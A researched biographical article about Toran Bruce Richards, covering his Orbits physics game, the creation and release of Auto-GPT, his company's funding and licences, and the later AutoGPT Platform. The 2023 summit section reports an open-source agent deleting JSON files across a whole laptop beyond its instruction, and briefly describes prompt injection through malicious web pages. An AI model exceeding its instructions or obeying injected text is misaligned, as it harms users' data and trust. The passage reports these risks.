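# Toran Bruce Richards: career from game developer to founder of AutoGPT

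## Games and simulation work as Significant Gravitas, 2018 to 2022

Toran Bruce Richards is a software developer best known for Auto-GPT, a program he released in March 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to work through a task step by step without a person prompting each step. OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*, a short profile from a British organisation that promotes open technology, is entirely about Auto-GPT. According to AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards*, the company's page about him, he is founder and chief executive of the business that grew out of the program. The project and the company later dropped the hyphen from the name. Before releasing Auto-GPT, he made games and simulations under the name Significant Gravitas, and most of the evidence about those years is what he wrote or said himself.

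GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. An agent is software that uses such a model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic's explainer for IBM, adds that an agent uses the result of each step to decide on the next one. Open-source software has code published under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share it. Its makers usually keep the code in a repository, a public store that also records every change. Auto-GPT's repository is on GitHub, a site where users can star a project to bookmark it, or fork it to make a copy they can work on separately.

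### From astrophysics to games development

In OpenUK's 2024 interview *A Fireside Chat*, Richards said he had believed from a young age that artificial intelligence and space were the two fields in which a person could do most for humanity. He first intended to study astrophysics, but then he saw a post from SpaceX. As he remembers it, the advice was that people who love physics and computers and want to work in the space industry should study games development rather than software engineering.

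This surprised him at first. His explanation is that a game has to draw a virtual world, which takes a lot of mathematics, and make it behave believably, which takes simulated physics, so a games student learns both in a way that a student of conventional programming may not. He changed course because of that one sentence. He arrived at university knowing nothing about programming and was, in his words, "way out of my depth", but he ended up spending all his free time building things.

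Richards told this story when he was already running an AI company, so the AI half of the ambition may have grown a little in hindsight. The space half has better support. The game he published as a student was about planets and gravity, and its stated aim was to interest children and adults in space and physics. The description appears in RAWG's *Orbits*, a game-database entry last modified in January 2019, so he wrote it at least five years before the interview.

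Richards studied game development at Edinburgh Napier University and graduated in 2020, according to *Toran Bruce Richards*, a speaker profile from AI Engineer, which organised a conference where he appeared in 2023. A post by Richards supports the date. In *After 2 Years*, an update for the game's players dated 5 August 2020, he wrote that university had at times kept him very busy but that "as of this summer that's finally behind me". He didn't name the university there or in the OpenUK interview, so AI Engineer is the only source for Edinburgh Napier. That is thin evidence, though nothing in the other accounts conflicts with it and Richards later worked from Edinburgh.

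### Orbits: The Sandbox

The student game was *Orbits: The Sandbox*, which Richards published on itch.io, a shop where independent developers publish their own work. Game Brain's database entry, *Orbits*, gives a first release date of 7 June 2018. The developer's log is consistent with that date, since its earliest listed update is version 1.05, from 10 June. The credited author is Significant Gravitas, without a personal name, and the attribution to Richards comes from AI Engineer.

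Richards described *Orbits* on its download page as an "N-body" space simulation and a tool for making gravitational art. An N-body simulation computes how N objects move when each one pulls on all the others. Newton's law gives the pull between any two as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For each object, the program adds up the pulls from all the others, accounting for direction, and divides the total by the object's mass to get its acceleration. It then updates every object's velocity and position for a small step in time and repeats the calculation from the new positions.

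The program has to advance in small steps like this because no general formula gives the future positions of three or more mutually attracting bodies, as one does for two. Other games in the genre work the same way. The Epic Games Store page for *Universe Sandbox*, a comparable game, advertises N-body simulation using Newtonian mechanics, with no supercomputer needed.

A home computer can still run out of time because the work grows quickly. If a program calculates each object's pull on every other object separately, N objects require N(N − 1) calculations per step, which is 90 for ten objects and 9,900 for a hundred. Richards addressed this in the game's first week with a version that used Newton's third law, as he explained to players in *Alpha 1.06* (Significant Gravitas, 2018). Under this law, every force comes with an equal and opposite one, so once the program knows how hard a planet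 pulls on its moon, it can reverse the direction and reuse the figure for the moon's pull on the planet. This halves the number of calculations to N(N − 1)/2, or 45 for ten objects and 4,950 for a hundred.

This is a standard optimization, and doubling the number of objects still roughly quadruples the work. But it suggests how much of the program Richards wrote himself. He built the game in Unity, a widely used game engine that handles jobs common to most games, such as drawing the scene and reading the mouse. Unity's standard physics pulls objects downwards, as on the ground, but has no ready-made setting for planets that attract one another. A developer has to write that part, and the post is about Richards rewriting it.

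The game has no goal, and the player can't lose. The simulation starts with the solar system, and the player can add objects, move them, change their physical properties or remove them (Richards recommended deleting the sun, "for very interesting results"). Version 1.06 also let players position objects precisely by hand or place new ones symmetrically. Symmetrically placed objects trace patterns as they fall around each other, which is where the "art" in the description comes from. Richards wrote that he had spent hours playing with the symmetry feature himself. RAWG's entry lists an older set of controls, including a button that saved the last few seconds of play as a short looping animation.

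After July 2018 he released nothing for two years. In August 2019 he promised a big update, and in October he announced that the beta, the second stage of development, was coming soon. He released it on 5 August 2020, in the summer he finished university. In *After 2 Years* he listed a redesigned interface, a three-dimensional camera and a tutorial. The game now also drew the predicted path of each object and gave objects a temperature, so that they could heat up, burn or break apart when they collided. He planned to add facts about space and links to learning materials.

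The game also stopped being free with the beta. Richards planned to give away the alpha (the first, rough version), charge half price for the beta, and charge full price for the finished game. The beta price was about $5.99, implying a full price of around $12. He meant to sell the finished game on itch.io and on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Early buyers would get every later version at no extra cost, and the alpha would stay available as a demo. Some people had evidently paid during the free stage, since Richards thanked them for it and in October 2019 had advertised a last chance to buy "at Alpha price". He may have been taking voluntary payments, which itch.io allows.

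He told players that regular updates would follow the beta. The log lists only one more, on 17 August 2020, and the game's status is still "in development". The full-price release on Steam seems never to have happened. There is also little sign of a large audience. The game averages 4.7 out of 5 on itch.io from six ratings and scores 52 per cent on Game Brain from six reviews, too few for either score to mean much.

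Richards kept the game's task board public, so players could follow his work, and he invited strangers to report bugs and make suggestions. This looks similar to his later approach with Auto-GPT, though he was sharing a list of tasks rather than open-sourcing the code, and by his own account he had kept the actual updates secret for those two years.

The AI Engineer profile lists one other early project, a virtual-reality game called *Memory Thief*, but gives no date or further description.

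### The name

Richards used the name Significant Gravitas for his game in June 2018 and went on using it for almost everything. It was his name on Twitter by March 2023. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces a 30 March post from "Significant Gravitas (@SigGravitas)". A Gizmodo article shows a 1 April post from the same account under the name Toran Bruce Richards. He most likely switched the account to his own name after Auto-GPT brought him attention. The GitHub account that holds the AutoGPT code is still called Significant Gravitas.

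Richards doesn't explain the name Significant Gravitas in his OpenUK interview or in his posts to players, so any account of its origin is a guess. It may come from Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, which has a spacecraft called *Experiencing A Significant Gravitas Shortfall*. SpaceX named one of its rocket landing ships *A Shortfall of Gravitas* after that spacecraft. According to Space Offshore's *A Shortfall of Gravitas*, Elon Musk announced the ship in 2018, the year the name Significant Gravitas appears on Richards' game. Richards had chosen his degree because of a SpaceX post, which also suggests a possible connection. If he did borrow the phrase, the novel is the closer match, because the SpaceX name lacks the word "significant". "Gravitas" is also an obvious pun for a game about gravity.

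### Selling game technology to other industries

After university Richards ran what he called a small business that brought video game technology to other industries. It sold real-time simulation and visualisation, in which a client could move through a scene or change something in it and see the result at once, as a player does. Game developers had spent decades making this fast on ordinary machines. Richards thought traditional businesses were easy to impress because they didn't take the technology seriously and hadn't noticed how far ahead it was.

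Richards mentioned governmental ecological centres and defence contractors as clients to OpenUK, but he named none of them and gave no details of contracts, projects or turnover. AI Engineer's profile lists ecological organisations and defence contractors, which is so similar that it may draw on what Richards had said and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Richards speaks of "us" and "our work", which suggests that he had at least one colleague, though he doesn't say how many.

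Sources disagree about when Richards started his studio, Significant Gravitas. According to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023), published 26 days after Auto-GPT's release, he had run it since 2018. Richards says the business began when he left university, which puts it in 2020 or later. Like Richards, AI Engineer places the games before the business.

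The two dates can both be right if they refer to different events. In 2018, Richards was a student who put the name Significant Gravitas on a game, and he could fairly call that the start of his studio in a career profile. The work for outside clients came after his degree. This reading fits the dates in the game's log, but it is an inference. A date of incorporation would help, but none of these accounts gives one. The OpenUK interview establishes only that the company Richards was running in 2024 was registered in the UK.

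The same split accounts for most of the disagreement over what kind of company it was. ETCentric called it a studio and Richards a game developer, while Belcic called it a "gaming and software development company". Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, used the description on Richards' LinkedIn page, of a company that applies software techniques from the video game industry outside gaming. This matches what Richards told OpenUK a year later, and is probably the best description of Significant Gravitas in the years just before Auto-GPT. The studio's motto, as ETCentric quoted it, was about "harnessing game technology for the good of the Earth and humanity", which also suggests that it did more than make games. Kahn wrote in the present tense in April 2023, so Richards was apparently still presenting the company this way after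 Auto-GPT had come out. Nobody gives a date for the end of the simulation work.

Richards told OpenUK that the work was at times fulfilling and that he enjoyed the effect it had on people. He left because providing a few clients with better visualisations fell far short of the "global impact" he had set himself as a mission. He recalled that OpenAI released its Davinci language model around this time and that he decided an AI revolution was about to happen. OpenAI used the Davinci name for several models between 2020 and 2022, so the remark doesn't date his change of direction more precisely.

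## How Richards built and released Auto-GPT in early 2023

After OpenAI's Davinci model convinced him that an AI revolution was coming, Richards started building with language models. He told OpenUK that he picked up each new technique as it appeared, and that the "holy grail" was an AI that could do things, not just predict the next word. He didn't name these experiments. His GitHub fundraising page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *torantulino*, mentions one other language-model project, Git-aid, a set of tools for managing repositories. But he listed it as current work alongside Auto-GPT, so it may not have come before Auto-GPT.

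### Two accounts of the origin

In April 2023, Richards told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, that Auto-GPT began as a way to email himself daily AI news. When OpenUK said in 2024 that he had created the program in a month, he replied that this wasn't fair, because it was "the culmination of many different projects" over a long period.

Both accounts can be true, since the first describes the task that prompted him to start and the second describes the experience he brought to it. A program that finds the day's news, picks out what matters and emails a summary already does several steps in a row without a person, so it is close to being an agent. The dates also suggest some earlier groundwork. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Richards was showing Auto-GPT to the public by 30 March, which is quick for someone starting from nothing. None of the earlier code is available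 to check, though, so this rests on his word and on plausibility.

Neither account mentions the business experiment that dominates the earliest documents. According to Know Your Meme, Richards first called the program EntrepreneurGPT and wanted to find out whether GPT-4 could thrive in business if he let it make the decisions. An early log of the experiment does list commands for checking the news and email. These could be left over from the news project, but almost any online assistant would need them.

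### How the loop worked

Richards told OpenUK that he saw a language model's prediction as a fair imitation of a single "thought", and that ordinary code, especially the kind used in games, could chain these thoughts into a "mind". On its own, a language model only takes in and returns text. It has no record of earlier requests unless they are sent again, and it can't open a web page or save a file. Auto-GPT was the code around the model that kept the record, carried out the actions and sent the results back to the model.

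He gave this explanation a year after the release, but the idea goes back to 2023. A later copy of the project's GitHub page, with a demonstration dated 16 April 2023, describes Auto-GPT as chaining "thoughts" to reach the user's goal. Richards hasn't said which games techniques he meant, but one likely candidate is the game loop, in which a program repeatedly reads the current state of the world and updates it by one step. *Orbits* moved its planets this way, and Auto-GPT uses a request to GPT-4 in place of the physics calculation.

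A message log from an early commit (a recorded change to a repository) shows the loop in its early form. GitLink's copy of the commit, *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*, has no date or author. The log opens with long instructions to GPT-4 under the name "Entrepreneur-GTP", spelled that way throughout. GPT-4's goals were to increase its net worth and to develop and manage businesses. It had to work without the user's help and could choose from a list of commands, such as searching Google, summarising a web page or saving something to long-term memory.

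GPT-4 had to answer in a fixed format: one command, followed by a thought, the reasoning behind it, a brief long-term plan and some constructive self-criticism. This let ordinary code reliably extract the command from a labelled field, which is much harder to do with free prose.

In the log, GPT-4 first requested a Google search for simple and profitable online business ideas. After receiving the results, it requested a summary of the first one and saved the list of ideas to memory. It then issued a command called "Evaluate and select ideas", which didn't exist, and got an error. Its next response contained thoughts but no command. After a prompt to continue, it worked around the problem by starting a second copy of GPT-4 to choose an idea. The copy chose blogging with affiliate marketing, which means earning commission when readers buy through links on the blog. GPT-4 then issued another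 command that didn't exist, got another error, and used another copy of itself to write a ten-step plan for the blog.

A person was probably doing the program's half of this log by hand. The two error messages have the same wording but different capitalization and punctuation, and the list of saved memories changes layout partway through, whereas code would normally print them the same way each time. Before automating the loop, Richards (presumably) seems to have tried it out as a conversation, carrying out GPT-4's commands himself and pasting in the results. The prompt to continue in the log was "NEXT COMMAND", the same words that the released program asked its users to type.

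GPT-4's reply put the command before the reasoning. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, the reasoning couldn't influence the command it followed. GPT-4 also wrote its self-criticism before the action had produced a result to learn from. The reasoning and self-criticism could help only at the next step, when GPT-4's input included its previous reply and the new result.

Memory was the other constraint. The instructions set a limit of 6,000 words, which matches the capacity of GPT-4's standard version, about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) or roughly 6,000 English words. Anything beyond that had to be dropped unless GPT-4 had saved it to the long-term list, which went back to the model with the instructions. By 9 April Richards and his contributors had added Pinecone, a database that can find stored text by similarity of meaning. The program could then store far more than GPT-4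 could read at once and load only the entries relevant to the current step.

Repeating all this at every step was expensive. OpenAI charged about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of GPT-4 input, so a request that filled the 8,000-token limit cost about 24 cents, not counting the output. Richards said a full day's development could cost as much as $20, enough for about 80 requests of that size, and he asked users for donations to cover it.

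Auto-GPT waited for the user's permission between steps. *Auto-GPT: An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment*, the project's README (the introduction on a repository's front page), describes the process in a copy archived on 9 April 2023. After each action, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to let the program continue or "exit" to stop it. Users could turn off this step with a "continuous mode". Although Richards was advertising Auto-GPT as a way to make GPT-4 fully autonomous, the README advised against using this mode, warning that the program might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised.

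### The code-testing demonstration

Motherboard described a demonstration in which Richards told Auto-GPT to improve and test some code, save its output and shut itself down. This was probably the video he posted on 1 April, when he announced that the program could now write and run Python code. Digital Trends' *Auto-GPT: 5 amazing things people have already done with it* (2023) describes that video step by step.

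The code was a small example file that did mathematical calculations. Auto-GPT read the file, assessed it and rewrote it to be faster and more reliable, describing each step aloud in a synthetic voice. It then added tests, which are short pieces of code that run a function and check the answer. When it ran them, one failed because of a misspelling of "radius". Auto-GPT corrected the spelling and ran the tests again. They passed, and it marked the task as complete.

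The failed test shows what the loop added. A chatbot could have rewritten the file and written the tests in a single answer, but the user would have had to run them, find the mistake and report it back. Auto-GPT included the error message in its next request as the result of the last action, so GPT-4 could respond to it. The instruction to shut down gave the loop a way to stop. Without one, it would keep requesting commands from GPT-4.

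The test was easy, however. Digital Trends pointed out that a person could have found and fixed the error in seconds, while Auto-GPT took about a minute. Richards wrote in his post that running code allowed the program to "self-improve", and Digital Trends presented the video under the heading of Auto-GPT improving its own code, but the file in the video was an example and not part of Auto-GPT. The demonstration shows that the program could use feedback on a small, well-defined job, which is much easier than improving the program itself would have been.

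### The release

The Auto-GPT repository was created on GitHub at 09:21 UTC on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, according to GitHub data indexed by Ecosyste.ms. Know Your Meme also dates the first version to 16 March. The release is usually dated to 30 March, when Richards posted a demonstration on Twitter and pointed readers to the code. Kahn's Fortune article also gives 30 March as the day he uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub.

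The creation date doesn't show when outsiders could first see the code, because a developer can create a repository privately and make it public later. But 30 March can't have been the beginning, because Richards called the video his "latest" demo, and the video file in an early fork of the repository is named "Auto-GPT-Demo-2". He most likely started the repository on 16 March and launched the program publicly on 30 March. He didn't give it a version number until later. The first entry in a mirror of Auto-GPT's version list is 0.1.0, dated 12 April.

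The early fork also preserves the repository's README from that time, which describes Auto-GPT as an experimental open-source application that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". This was the old EntrepreneurGPT goal, and it was already out of date, since Richards wrote in a post on 30 March that people could now give the program any task they liked. The README still had the business description on 9 April and was only later changed to "whatever goal you set".

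The README warned that Auto-GPT was "not a polished application or product" and might perform poorly in complex, real-world business, and it asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results. The early log ends with a plan for a blog, and none of these documents indicates that the program made money.

### @SigGravitas and Karpathy's post

Richards announced all of this on Twitter as @SigGravitas, which the README listed as the developer's account. He used it to show one new feature at a time. *AutoGPT* (Brevis Research, 2026), an anonymous compilation that should be treated with some caution, lists a post about the new voice on 31 March, the code post on 1 April and an example called Chef-GPT on 2 April. Chef-GPT was meant to find a recipe online, rewrite it to a higher standard and save it.

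The code post brought Richards a much larger audience. On 2 April, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had led AI at Tesla and recently returned to OpenAI, quote-posted it to his followers. He called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for language models. He wrote that "1 GPT call is just like 1 instruction on a computer" and that people could string such calls together into programs. This resembles Richards' idea of chaining thoughts, except that Karpathy's analogy was to a computer rather than a mind.

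Karpathy also proposed a "reflect" phase for learning, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Machines Are Getting Better at Coding, Should You Be Worried?* In this phase, the program would judge how a run had turned out, save it to memory and use it as an example in later prompts. That would address part of the weakness in the early log, where the criticism came before the outcome.

Karpathy's post had more than 4,700 likes after ten days, and Know Your Meme credits it with the surge of interest in Auto-GPT, but it probably wasn't the only cause. According to Brevis Research, someone other than Richards had submitted the repository to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, about an hour before Karpathy posted. Brevis Research also counts 4.2 million views for the code post, compared with about 40,000 for the launch post two days earlier, and gives much of the credit to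 Richards' talk of self-improvement. But those totals date from 2026 and include views from people who came through Karpathy's post, so they can't separate its effect from that of Richards' talk of self-improvement.

Two other accounts are easy to confuse with @SigGravitas, Richards's personal account. The early README described @En_GPT as the account of "the AI itself", a leftover from the Entrepreneur-GPT experiment. @Auto_GPT is the project's account for announcements. Brevis Research dates it to 4 April 2023, and later versions of the README link to it.

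### Stars and press coverage in April 2023

The repository had more than 8,000 stars within a week after its release, according to Analytics India Magazine. Know Your Meme reports that it was the top trending repository on GitHub worldwide on 3 April and had passed 33,000 stars by 12 April. Brevis Research cites an archived copy of the page from 14 April showing 49,200 stars. If that figure is right, Auto-GPT was by then gaining about as many stars in a day as it had in its first week.

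Auto-GPT's version list is better evidence that people were getting involved than its stars, which take one click and don't show that anyone ran the program. GitHub numbers bug reports, requests and proposed code changes in a single sequence, and Auto-GPT's went from 1,017 on 13 April to 1,973 on 16 April. The project gained more than 950 items in about three days, a month after Richards started it. In the same few days, he moved the repository from his personal GitHub account, Torantulino, to the Significant Gravitas account.

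The press paid more attention to Auto-GPT than to Richards. Digital Trends introduced him only as the developer behind the Significant Gravitas account. Kahn credited him with the first "AutoGPT", which Kahn used as a term for a whole category of software, but the headline was about BabyAGI, a simpler program by the investor Yohei Nakajima. Analytics India Magazine called Significant Gravitas a games development company and wrongly described Auto-GPT as a "self learning model". Auto-GPT sent requests to OpenAI's models but did not retrain them.

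The magazine reported that Richards believed Auto-GPT could save people from mass job losses caused by closed-source AI, because everyone would have their own team of agents. It also directed readers who couldn't install the program to a thread where they could post a task, and Richards would run some of the best ones and record the results for them. On his fundraising page, he introduced himself as "a Game and Software Developer from Scotland".

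## From open-source project to company, 2023 to 2026

By the middle of April 2023, strangers were sending Richards hundreds of bug reports and proposed changes to Auto-GPT. Within weeks he had a company, Determinist Ltd, which trades as AutoGPT. CorpSignals' *Determinist Ltd*, a page of British company-register data, dates its founding to 17 May 2023, but Richards (2024), in *Case study*, a piece for OpenUK, dates it to July 2023. May is probably when the company was legally registered and July when regular work began, though Richards doesn't explain his date. According to AI Engineer's page on the company, it had venture capital funding and hired most of the project's maintainers, who review outsiders' changes and decide what goes into the code.

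### The $12 million from Redpoint

The company announced in October 2023 that it had raised $12 million. A colleague introduced only as Craig shared the news at the end of *The Future of Work* (2023), a talk by Richards, Silen Naihin and Reinier van der Leer at the AI Engineer Summit in San Francisco. Craig named the investor as Redpoint Ventures, an American venture capital firm. AutoGPT posted the news on Twitter on 13 October. The deal itself may predate these announcements.

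Redpoint's portfolio page confirms a seed (early-stage) investment in 2023 but gives no amount. Craig credited Redpoint with the whole $12 million, but AI Engineer describes it as one of the investors, so others may have contributed part of the money.

OpenUK asked Richards whether he had considered British funding and, if so, why he hadn't taken it. He replied that he had considered a wide range of sources and that Redpoint was the best partner, partly because of its history in open source and commitment to it. Craig had given the same reason on stage. Neither said whether a British investor had made an offer.

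Richards told OpenUK that he had released the code openly because individuals should have the same tool as the corporations that might use it to automate expensive jobs, much the same reason he had given in 2023. He also saw a commercial advantage in open source generally, since large companies often prefer software that doesn't depend on one supplier staying in business.

He said taking American money had not meant becoming an American company, and the legal documents support this. AutoGPT's *Terms of Use* (2024), dated 3 October, name Determinist Ltd as the operator of the product's website. Another version of the terms adds that Determinist is registered in England and Wales, with its principal office in Altrincham, near Manchester. The company's own documents use the name Determinist from October 2024 on, though some accounts say Significant Gravitas Ltd raised the $12 million.

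Redpoint and the OpenUK case study both place the company in Edinburgh. This needn't conflict with the Altrincham address, which about 1,400 companies share and which CorpSignals thinks is probably virtual. The staff work remotely. According to Richards, AutoGPT had eight full-time employees and seven part-time contractors at the end of 2024, some in America and others in Europe and Asia.

CorpSignals lists one employee, one director and current assets of £7.7 million. The staff figure may come from older accounts, or the company may have hired people abroad through other firms. The assets would be consistent with the company having spent only part of its $12 million, which was worth a little under £10 million in October 2023, but that interpretation depends on the year of the accounts.

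### The team at the 2023 summit

Richards spoke for about half a minute in San Francisco. He introduced himself as AutoGPT's creator, said he was excited to show what "the brilliant minds at AutoGPT" had been working on, and handed over to Naihin. Naihin did most of the talking, and van der Leer covered the open-source project. Van der Leer appears as "Poots" in the transcript and again in AI Engineer's profile of Richards, almost certainly because his username, pwuts, was misheard.

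Van der Leer, introduced as the project's primary open-source developer, reported that the repository had reached 150,000 stars the week before. He said the project also had more than 460 contributors and 47,000 online community members.

Naihin was one of the founding AI engineers, and his own website also lists him as lead maintainer and head of research and development. To illustrate the goal, he opened with chores that an agent might take over, such as copying sales leads from Google and LinkedIn into a spreadsheet. He didn't show AutoGPT doing them.

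The team had also built tools for other developers. Forge was a template for making a new agent, and a separate interface let developers watch an agent work and improve it. Both used Agent Protocol, a standard for giving an agent a task, running its steps and exchanging files with it. Any agent that followed the standard could use AutoGPT's tools, even if its code was otherwise unrelated to AutoGPT's.

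One of those tools was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well an agent performs. Naihin said the team needed it because a pull request (a proposed change to the code) arrived every two hours in the early days, and nobody could tell which ones made the program better. With a benchmark, maintainers could compare scores before and after a change. The success rate across several open-source agents rose from about 35 to 55 per cent during August 2023. Naihin called the data very noisy and said he wouldn't put it in a research paper. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were.

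He was frank about the dangers. In a prompt injection, an agent reads a web page containing hidden or malicious instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Naihin showed a report from someone who had asked a different open-source agent to delete the JSON data files in one folder, and the agent had deleted JSON files across the whole laptop. He thought agents would need full access to a computer to do everything a person can. He also thought businesses couldn't accept even a 99 per cent success rate, since one wrongly sent email might lose a contract.

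The talk shows roughly how the work was divided by then. Naihin spoke for research and testing, van der Leer for the repository and its volunteers, and Craig for funding and recruitment. Richards's half a minute on stage doesn't show how much code he was still writing, but he was no longer the project's only public voice. Craig ended by inviting people to join and help build the "world's best open source generalist agent".

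### From Auto-GPT to the AutoGPT Platform

To use the original Auto-GPT, a person had to download the code, set it up on their own computer and connect it to a paid OpenAI account. By July 2024, the project's README described a replacement in which users design agents as flowcharts. Richards (2024) formally announced it on 24 September in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*.

On the Platform, a user builds an agent by connecting blocks on a screen. Each block performs one action, such as reading an email, sending text to a language model, or choosing between two branches. The output of one block becomes the input of the next. One example in the README is an agent that follows a YouTube channel, transcribes each new video, has a language model turn the transcript into a blog post, and publishes the post.

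The finished agent runs on either AutoGPT's server or the user's own. An outside event, in this case a new video, can start it at any time, which is what Richards meant by a "continuous" agent. In Auto-GPT's earlier continuous mode, the word meant that the program kept going without asking permission for each step.

The larger change was that users of the Platform, as launched, laid out the possible steps in advance, whereas in Auto-GPT, GPT-4 had chosen every action after receiving the result of the last one. A language model might handle only some of the Platform's steps, or none. Richards defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow" and wrote that it needn't involve AI. By the usual definition, in which a model chooses the actions, some of these agents would count as ordinary automation.

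The change had a good practical basis, because small error rates compound over many steps. If a program has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job, a 50-step job succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Fixing the order of the steps removes one source of error, because the model can no longer invent a command or stray from the task. Richards promised "reliable and predictable" execution on these grounds. But a model inside a block can still write a bad email, and the user has to know in advance what steps the job needs.

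AutoGPT's *Introducing Agent Blocks* (2024), published on 22 November, announced an extension to the design that let users package a whole agent as a single block. Other agents could then call that block, much as many programs can use the same function. The post's example is a sales system made of four agents. The first collects possible customers, the second finds their email addresses, the third writes messages based on recent company news, and the fourth saves these as drafts in an email service.

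The post described the original AutoGPT as a "jack-of-all-trades", limited by having to be good at everything, and predicted that users would deal with a few top-level agents directing hundreds or thousands of specialists. This was a clear departure from the generalist agent Craig had recruited for a year earlier. The company still described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual task, as its goal, but now expected to get there by combining specialists. It gave no test results showing that four agents did the sales job better than one. The post's byline is "Otto, Chief Automation Octopus", the company's mascot, but AutoGPT's author page credits it to Richards.

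Progress was slower than Richards had expected. He had told OpenUK that in 2024 the technology would become "an indispensable part" of people's lives all over the world. Five weeks before the end of that year, AutoGPT was still inviting readers of the Agent Blocks post to join a waiting list.

### The two licences

Auto-GPT came out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Another company could have turned it into a paid service that competed with Richards, without paying him.

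The Platform's code has a different licence, Polyform Shield. It lets people read, change and run the code, including inside a business, but not use it in a product that competes with AutoGPT's. Richards wrote in the launch post that a company could, for example, run an AutoGPT agent behind its own service for writing web articles, or use one to prepare a consulting report. It couldn't sell outsiders direct access to the Platform or put a new interface around it and market that as a rival.

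He argued that the restriction allowed AutoGPT to publish more. Companies normally keep the code for their servers and marketplaces private, and he said a viable business usually couldn't share this much. This is reasonable up to a point, since a developer can inspect the Platform's code and run it without paying AutoGPT. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular kinds of use. EliteContentMarketer, a software review site, therefore calls the Platform "source-available", though AutoGPT still calls it open source.

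The restriction also partly conflicts with Richards's stated reason for the original release. Individuals can still use the technology to automate work, as he wanted. But someone with little money can't build a competing agent service from the Platform's code, although they could have built one from Auto-GPT's in 2023.

The change didn't affect code that had already been released. The new licence applies only to the folder containing the Platform, and Richards wrote in 2024 that most of the repository remained under MIT. The original agent is still in the repository as AutoGPT Classic. But its licence matters less over time because the company's main product is now in the restricted folder.

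### The GitHub security programme

In March 2025 three members of the team attended training run by GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which pays maintainers to spend three weeks improving their projects' security. They were van der Leer, Bently, and Nicholas Tindle, whom GitHub describes as an AutoGPT maintainer. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* gives the funding as $10,000. AutoGPT (2025) announced its participation on 28 August.

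The team found that its security policy wasn't ready for the most serious reports from outside researchers. It also found that an intruder could have got in through flaws in its GitHub workflows, the scripts that run automatically when someone changes the code. It fixed the workflows with GitHub's help, rewrote the policy, and set up tools to scan the code for known kinds of weakness, including a check on every pull request. GitHub counted 28 follow-up tasks, some for GravitasML, the team's small program for reading structured text from language models.

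This work was useful for a project that accepts code from strangers. It mostly protects the software from attackers and careless contributors. It wouldn't by itself stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious web page or deleting the wrong files, the two problems Naihin had raised in 2023.

### The product and Richards' role in 2026

By August 2026 users no longer had to draw the flowchart themselves. According to AI Engineer, a feature called AutoPilot built the agent from a request in plain English, and a dashboard showed each agent's runs, costs and any decisions waiting for a person. This brought back some of the appeal of Auto-GPT, where a user only had to state a goal, but AutoPilot produced an agent that the user could inspect, edit and run again.

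AutoGPT goes further in its product summary from late November 2026, offering "a team of AI experts". Max finds sales prospects, Maria writes for search engines, Jules drafts LinkedIn posts and Kai sorts the inbox. Otto, now "Head of AI", coordinates them, much as the Agent Blocks post had predicted. People who want exact control can still use the visual builder. Customers can pay for a plan, buy credits as they go, or run the Platform on their own machines and pay for their own computing and models.

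Richards was still chief executive in August 2026, according to AI Engineer, and AutoGPT's page about him says he leads the team building the Platform. The only funding AI Engineer mentions is the $12 million from 2023.

### Stars and forks since 2024

When OpenUK interviewed Richards in 2024, the repository had 156,000 stars and 49,000 forks. Stars have since grown by about a fifth and forks have fallen by about 6 per cent, based on later figures from AI Engineer and two software directories, Legost and OpenAlternative.

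| Date | Stars | Forks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 150,000 | not given | van der Leer |
| 2024 | 156,000 | 49,000 | OpenUK |
| June 2026 | not given | 46,188 | Legost |
| August 2026 | 186,900 | 46,000 | AI Engineer |
| About October 2026 | 187,630 | not given | OpenAlternative |

AutoGPT's fork count has fallen since 2024. Forks can disappear when people delete their copies or close their accounts, and old copies of Auto-GPT may account for much of the drop.

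Richards was too generous when he told OpenUK that the forks represented nearly 50,000 projects "trying to build impactful things" with AutoGPT's technology. Making a fork takes one click, many people never change theirs, and forking is also the normal first step in proposing a change to the original. Van der Leer's figure of 460 contributors, from a few months earlier, better indicates how many people had done substantial work on the project, though it leaves out anyone who built something separate.

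AutoGPT is no longer the most popular agent project on GitHub. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025, had about 388,000 stars by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). That was roughly twice AutoGPT's total.
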